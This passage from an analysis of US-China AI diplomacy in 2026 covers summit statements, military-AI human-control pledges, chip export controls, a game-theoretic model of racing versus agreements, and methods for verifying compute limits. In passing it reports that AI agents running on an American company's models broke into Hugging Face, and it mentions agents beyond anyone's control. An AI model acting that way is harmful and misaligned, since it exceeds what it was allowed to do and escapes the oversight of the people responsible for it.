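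Chinese state media were less receptive to the offer than the ambassador was. A China Daily editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions. American rules already limited direct sales of advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few. The new measures target companies that use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

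The chip measures were the closest thing to a binding limit on AI that the two governments announced that autumn. But they bind companies under American law and restrict China's access to computing power, and the United States accepted no restriction on its own AI development.

The timing was similar in 2015, when Obama threatened sanctions before Xi's visit, but that threat gave Xi something to gain by agreeing. In 2026 Washington had already announced the restrictions when the presidents met, and it did not publicly offer to lift them in return for an AI agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more.

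### "Minimum guardrails" and "globalist regulation"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech to the other APEC leaders the same day, Trump described super intelligence as almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. He added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

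Xi took a different position in their meeting. According to the Chinese account, translated in HotNews' *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, he said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control at all times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treated the contrast as the day's main news.

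Yet Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said they did not go into what "minimum" meant. The next day in Washington he spoke of "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Neither government has published a list of the guardrails, so for now the phrase indicates only a shared interest.

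Trump's statements are easier to reconcile if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and would accept modest rules agreed directly with Xi. The word "globalist" supports that reading, but the phrase "anything to control" counts against it. Beijing wants a larger role for the United Nations but has described the bilateral dialogue as a step toward global rules. A text that applied only to the two countries at first might therefore suit both leaders, since Trump could present it as a deal with Xi while Xi, in line with Beijing's position, described it as a first step toward global rules.

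### Human involvement in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no restrictions on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks, which is equally general. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons.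 The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the 2024 promise did, but the evidence that China accepted it is weaker.

Bessent's wording also leaves the scope uncertain. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks a target, but a rule for "major" operations might not. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve an entire operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

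On a loose reading, the promise would change little. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for human judgment over the use of force. On 30 September 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. A rule on major operations would hardly obstruct those plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The loose reading would permit this, because an officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds is still involved in the decision.

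Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States must stay ahead. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that American laboratories were the best defence. This was an odd claim, because agents running on an American company's models had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, in July. It suggests that the intrusion had not convinced him that both countries' systems pose the same kind of danger.

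### The November round and the Miami summit

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group United Daily News, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the second round of the dialogue, again within the trade consultations. On 24 November Caixin, the Chinese magazine that published Abiri's article, still described the round as due that month, so its editors did not count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. It is unconfirmed whether officials met on the 27th, and no public account of a meeting, or of any text from it, appears to have followed by the end of November.

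Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government had announced an AI agreement for Miami by late November. The leaders will also have to divide their time between AI, trade and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing should negotiate "night and day" before the summit to prevent more export controls. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce expires a few weeks after Miami.

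Specialists do not expect a binding limit soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied in the short term if each side explained how it sees the risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes judging the summits by whether they lead to working arrangements. The trade talks are ahead by that test, because the new Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, while the incident channel has no published rules.

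### The incident or the calendar

The September agreement came about ten weeks after the July intrusion, but the summit alone could explain it. In May, two months before the intrusion, the White House announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, and the two countries promised to support each other as hosts of the APEC and G20 summits (Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*). Summits in 2023 and 2024 had also produced results on AI without any accident. Officials preparing for Xi's visit would have been looking for things to announce that required few concessions, and a dialogue requires fewer than most agreements.

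The intrusion explains the content of the September agreement better than its date. The Hindustan Times' account of the May fact sheet covers rare earths, aircraft and soybeans, but not AI. By September the two sides had agreed on a channel for incidents like the intrusion, and Bessent's list of topics included AI agents beyond anyone's control. This evidence is circumstantial, because the passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not refer to the intrusion, and other things changed over the summer, including the capabilities of the models. Chan gives another reason for the American shift, which is that Trump's confidence in the US lead made him more comfortable with talks.

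The September summit would probably still have led to a dialogue on AI without the July intrusion, though perhaps not to an incident channel. It seems much less likely that the intrusion would have led to anything by September if no summit had been planned. The intrusion was frightening and gave officials a subject to discuss, while the summit set a deadline. That deadline also limited what they could do, because they had five days between the New York talks and the announcement.

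### What text was ready

Neither government seems to have had detailed language prepared. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reported that the policy window had opened, both sides were willing, and the remaining question was how to proceed. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said the governments had left specific matters for November because time had been very short in September.

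The article then said the two sides should agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. It said they should also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report, and that they should bring more countries into the discussion. This is an agenda and contains no treaty language. The point about failures to report goes further than anything in the September accounts because it implies a duty with consequences. However, state media can suggest ideas that negotiators never propose.

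Pre-drafted text could have helped here more than in most of the earlier cases, because little was missing and most of it was technical: a definition of an incident, a time limit, a form for the message and a list of contacts. Experts finished drafting the two Chernobyl treaties 111 days after the explosion. By 4 November, 111 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the United States and China had still not published a definition of an AI incident.

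Lack of time explains the delay better in September than in November. Officials had eight weeks between the two summits, long enough to write a few pages if both governments wanted them. They may have made progress in private. If they did not, the delay suggests that at least one government was comfortable with a channel that so far commits it to nothing.

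## What would make Washington and Beijing willing at the same time

Limiting AI development would require the two governments to give up far more than agreeing on what counts as an incident would. Both have reasons to want a limit, but for now each has stronger reasons to keep developing AI.

### Washington's interests

The main American objection is that the United States is ahead. CBS News reported that after the September summit, Trump put the lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he was "not looking to open it up". Scher and colleagues estimated it at only about six months. Either way, a limit would stop the United States from pressing its advantage.

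Republicans in Congress object to domestic rules on the same grounds. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying in September that rushing regulation into law would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

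A treaty may also seem unnecessary. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, points out that the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, and Wilkinson and colleagues agree. They cite figures of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States and $98 billion for China's AI investment in 2025. A cap on training could make much of that spending less profitable.

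The best American reason to want a limit is that American law does not apply to Chinese laboratories. Only Beijing can restrain the companies whose models Bessent blames for AI-based attacks. But so far Washington has preferred to deny China computing power. On 20 November Trump called exports of advanced chips "destructive" because, he said, they had helped other countries catch up. He also said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

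### Beijing's interests

China's government has also rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that Beijing sees them as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Amodei's September essay gave Beijing grounds for that view, because he wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they could slow down safely. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance. An argument that might persuade Washington to slow down therefore made the idea less acceptable in Beijing.

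Chinese leaders also have reason to think they can still win. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire, the former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent says China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times, but he also says China is ordering few American chips because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for a limit. The military stakes are high too. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

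Xi has spoken more openly than Trump about losing control of AI. He warned of it in June 2026 and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, writes that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that AI should not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare should have special protection. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who wrote alongside him, would let only humans start a cyberattack on such systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed these ideas, which would restrict how a country uses AI but not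 which systems it trains.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented values shows how fear of catastrophe could change both governments' calculations. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a kept agreement at 40. If anyone races, a catastrophe happens with probability *r* and subtracts 1,000 from each government's payoff.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 50 − 1,000*r*. A government that races secretly while its rival holds back expects 100 − 1,000*r*, and the rival expects −1,000*r*.

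| Risk of catastrophe | Both race | Both keep the agreement | Cheat while the rival keeps it | Keep it while the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 40 | 95 | −5 |
| 3% | 20 | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| 8% | −30 | 40 | 20 | −80 |

Below 1%, both governments would rather race than make an agreement. Between 1% and 6%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off with an agreement but each would gain by secretly breaking it. Above 6%, cheating is worth less than 40, so each government keeps the agreement as long as it expects the other to.

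Even then, a government that expects its rival to race will race too, because at 8% it prefers −30 to −80. Let *q* be its confidence that the rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice when

*q* ≥ 50 ÷ (1,000*r* − 10).

At a risk of 8%, a government must be at least 71% confident in its rival. At 11%, 50% is enough.

The outcome depends on the government with the lower estimate of the risk. If Washington puts the risk at 8% and Beijing at 3%, Washington would keep an agreement but Beijing would gain by cheating, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. If either government puts the risk below 1%, it will not want to sign. The more frightened government could offer the other compensation, as rich countries did over HFCs, but would still have to worry about cheating. A shock that frightens only one government is therefore unlikely to produce a stable limit.

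Each government must also work out what the other believes, and public statements are poor evidence of that. Trump has dismissed the danger but has also called for "minimum guardrails". Xi warns of losing control, but his government refuses to slow down. Taken literally, Trump's dismissal would put Washington below 1%. Beijing could be in either of the two lower ranges.

### What verification changes

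Verification matters most between 1% and 6%. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to rejoin the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 100 − 50*d* − 1,000*r*, and it stops paying when

*d* ≥ (60 − 1,000*r*) ÷ 50.

If both governments put the risk at 5%, a 20% chance of detection is enough. At 3% they need a 60% chance, and at 1% they need certain detection, which no inspectors can provide. Two frightened governments could therefore accept fairly weak inspections.

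In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how early a pause in AI development must come. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses and the follower cheats, the follower has fewer of the leader's ideas left to learn from as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. During that time the leader can discover the cheating and restart. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months deters the follower, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

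The margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. If computing power doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors must therefore detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In the main example, after 18.9 months the inspections needed would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

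Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the rest, so the dates are only illustrative. Gan's explanation of why an agreement weakens is more convincing. It suggests that a treaty would give inspectors more time if it also slowed the growth of computing power.

### Which assumptions matter

The simple model gives both countries equal odds of winning. If Washington thinks its odds are 80%, it expects a payoff of 80 − 1,000*r* from a race and prefers an agreement only when the risk, *r*, passes 4%. A Chinese government that accepted 20% odds would prefer an agreement at any level of risk. But if each government puts its own odds at 70%, each prefers an agreement only when the risk passes 3%, so overconfidence in both capitals can prevent an agreement that would benefit both.

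The model also assumes that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that it is 4% with one racer and 10% with two. If its rival races, a government now expects −40 from stopping and −50 from racing, so it would rather stop. Zartman associates this game of chicken with serious talks, but it also makes an agreement harder to enforce. If inspectors catch one country cheating, the other no longer wants to resume racing, and the cheat knows this. Gan likewise finds that the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if following through would be worth the extra cost and danger. Otherwise the parties need another penalty, such as trade sanctions.

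A third assumption is that an agreement removes the danger if both countries keep it. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if the two countries race. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7% if the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger everywhere, but only to 79% if the other country also finishes. A pause is worth much less to both governments if they have no plan for what follows it.

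### How inspection can reveal too much

Gan's monitoring costs include the resources inspections use but not the secrets they reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that these secrets are the main obstacle to agreement, because inspectors also learn things that help their own side in a war or an arms race. They reason that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, since rivals could save enormous sums by limiting arms and a country could prove its compliance by admitting enough inspectors.

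Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than that, no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

The simple model illustrates both requirements. Suppose one country learns enough from inspections to raise its chance of winning a race from 50% to *p*. At a risk of 3%, it would expect 100*p* − 30 from racing, so it would abandon an agreement worth 40 once *p* passed 70%.

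| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of detection needed | Highest odds that inspections may give the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 3% | 60% | 70% |
| 5% | 20% | 90% |

As the risk rises, inspectors need to see less and the agreement can survive more leaks. At a 1% risk, inspectors would have to catch every violation while learning nothing else of value.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which spies could monitor. But analysts can usually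 judge how damaging an inspection would have been only from the complaints of governments that refused it, and those governments may have had other reasons to refuse.

### Chips, data centres and model weights

Counting a country's chips shows how much computing power it has, but not how it uses that power. A full count would still put China at a disadvantage. Leicht lists smuggling among the things Beijing would have to expose, and inspectors would also see how well China's own chip industry was doing. Washington could use both to tighten its export controls. A list of sites could also be used to choose targets, which matters under a treaty like MIRI's that lets members bomb data centres.

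Like Scher and colleagues, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes that outsiders can detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but concedes that this figure rests on a single analysis. For such sites, the two governments might rely on their own intelligence, including satellites and spies, as the naval powers did with warships. Finding smaller sites would require inspectors, who might also see customers' data or military work on the same machines. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a secretive state more than an open one, especially where the military runs the sites. China would therefore probably find inspections harder to accept, though American companies that work for the Pentagon also have secrets to protect.

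Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most sensitive material to open to inspection because anyone who copies them has the model and could gain the advantage the inspected country wants to protect. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States has at least as much to lose if its models are better. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so for those models, the objection applies mainly to the training methods.

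### Checking without seeing everything

Good verification would let inspectors answer one question and learn nothing else. Inspectors came close under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. They distinguished missile types by measuring neutron emissions, with little disruption to the host. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to convince every expert.

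Checking where a chip is, or how much it has computed, should be easier than checking whether a model is dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites earlier work on verifying the location of AI chips. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The reply reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

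Sampling could check compliance while revealing less about training. An operator would first seal records of everything its chips did. Inspectors would then pick a few segments at random, and a computer trusted by both governments would rerun them and report only whether the results matched. The rest of the records would stay sealed. If forbidden work filled 5% of the segments, 18 checks would have a 60% chance of finding some of it (1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>), which is the chance the simple model requires at a 3% risk. But sampling cannot find undeclared chips, and the two governments would first have to build a computer that both trusted.

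The newest research leaves large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after inspectors find a violation. It adds that sovereignty or commercial interests may block verification before technical limits do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that publishing verification methods could also help people evade them.

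*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a more modest start, with the two governments exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on what their AI can do. This would help each judge how close the other was to dangerous systems. The updates could also alarm a government by showing that its rival was further ahead than it had thought, so it may be safer to exchange locations first.

### Testing the conditions for a deal

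In the model, shared harm matters only if it raises both governments' estimates of future risk. Chernobyl and COVID-19 both showed that equal damage does not reliably predict cooperation. An accident that killed nobody could make both governments more willing to negotiate than a deadly one would, if engineers in both countries concluded that their own systems might fail in the same way.

Rough parity makes a limit more attractive to the leader, who can no longer count on winning, but it also makes cheating more dangerous. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the assumed cost. The two governments might therefore become willing to sign just as an agreement became harder to police, unless verification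 improved first.

Verification is practical only if both governments can accept the loss of secrets as well as the expense. China would have less to lose if inspectors could count chips without learning where they came from. The United States would most want to protect the weights and methods of its best models. In principle, neither concern rules out sampling.

The leaders must also be able to commit their countries. Trump and Xi get on well, but Trump's remark in Shenzhen, reported by The Straits Times, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" shows how much depends on the two men. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case, would not begin until 2035. Thirty-four senators could block a treaty. Trump may still be more able than a Democrat to persuade Republican senators, who would find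 it harder to accuse him of weakness toward China. Xi faces fewer formal obstacles, but he would have to impose a limit on an army and an industry that want faster progress.

A shared threat from criminals or terrorists is the easiest condition to meet. Bessent has named misuse by non-state groups as a topic for the talks. In *中美AI对话为何“再重要不过”？* (马, 2026), the president of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, says that neither country wants anyone to use AI to attack financial systems or steal data. Leicht points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which China and Russia joined the United States in restraining a third country.

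This threat is a reason to agree to a limit only if the limit reduces it. If the danger from criminals is the same whether or not the two countries race, it lowers every payoff by the same amount and changes no decision. But if an agreement to secure dangerous models cut that danger by two percentage points, the agreement would be worth 60 instead of 40. Both governments would then prefer it to racing, whatever the level of risk, and cheating would stop being worthwhile at a 4% risk. A third-party threat is therefore a stronger argument for rules on testing, releasing and guarding models than for a cap on how powerful they become.

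### Shocks that would drive them apart

A shock can also make an agreement less likely. In the model, its effect depends on which number it changes:

| Shock | What it changes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same loss of control occurs in American and Chinese systems | Both estimates of risk rise | Closer to a limit |
| Criminals use AI in a major attack | Joint security rules become more valuable | Closer to rules on access |
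| An AI accident harms only one country | One estimate rises, and the rival may blame carelessness | Uncertain |
| One government blames the other for an AI attack | Each has less confidence in the other's restraint | Further apart |
| One country makes a sudden technical advance | The leader's odds improve | Further apart |
| AI proves decisive in a war | The prize for winning grows | Further apart |

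The last case may already be happening. Chen Yixin supported his claim about military struggle by citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. If such successes doubled the value of winning to 200, each government would prefer an agreement only if the risk were above 6%, and would comply with it only if the risk were above 16%.

An attack whose origin is unclear would be especially dangerous. Jiang and Sisson warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered an intrusion into a nuclear command network.

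Spying scandals also reduce trust. In November Nvidia's chief executive resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the affair had compromised company secrets. The case did not stop the Shenzhen summit, but it could make it harder to defend any plan to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

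### The case that no deal is possible

Leicht thinks governments will almost certainly not agree on international rules before a crisis. Besides the weak American incentive and the cost of verification, he argues governments disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as consumer regulation. When AI became prominent, heads of government took over from technical advisers, reopened earlier compromises and nearly abandoned the law. He expects the same in US-China negotiations, and would prepare only for narrow agreements that respond to a particular event.

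Events in 2026 have weakened the first part of this argument. Leicht wrote that the United States did not want other countries to do more about AI, but Bessent has since pressed Beijing for an incident channel and complained about Chinese models. Leicht's point about changing priorities is stronger, but it also applies to crisis agreements, which the next generation of models could upset just as quickly. Waiting for a crisis also works only if the first serious one leaves governments able to respond, which MIRI doubts.

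Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible, whether or not it concerns AI, because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to overturn it. But under Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals do not need to trust each other or share aims if inspections reliably expose cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims in 1963 and still kept the test ban, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger for an AI limit that would require intrusive inspections.

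Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must be open to a deal in principle before negotiators can usefully discuss enforcement, and that even then each will hold out for better terms. Better inspection technology cannot create that openness on its own, but it may contribute to it, because a government that expects any agreement to be unenforceable has little reason to seek one.

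Other opponents think a limit would be a mistake even if both governments could agree on it, partly because of the benefits it would give up. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that states want to restrain military competition without losing civilian uses of the same technology. If a cap delayed medicines or economic growth so much that a kept agreement was worth only 20, the risk would have to pass 3% before both governments preferred the agreement to racing. Trump, who describes the technology as almost completely good, presumably expects these losses to be large. A limit that left existing models and most specialised uses alone would reduce them.

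Johnson and Cruz fear a Chinese victory more than the technology. In the model, this fear makes a kept agreement more attractive. Suppose losing the race is worth −100 instead of 0. A government with even odds of winning then expects −1,000*r* from a race, so it prefers a kept agreement at any level of risk. A government that gives itself an 80% chance of winning prefers one once the risk exceeds 2%, rather than 4%. But the fear also makes being deceived worse. At a risk of 8%, a government must be 83% confident that its rival will comply, up from 71%. People who dread losing should therefore demand strict verification, though not necessarily reject a limit.

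They have a stronger case against restraint by the United States alone. Gan finds that some domestic rules can raise the danger worldwide while a rival keeps racing, because they slow the leader late in development and let the follower catch up when systems are very capable. But in Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause, which cuts it to 27%. After 12 months the follower overtakes the leader, so a longer pause needs both countries to take part.

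Both camps could treat a government's offer to give something up as evidence that it is willing. Washington could propose relaxing a chip restriction in return for a Chinese commitment on AI, or Beijing could offer to let foreign inspectors count the chips in one data centre. Neither had publicly made such an offer by the end of November 2026.
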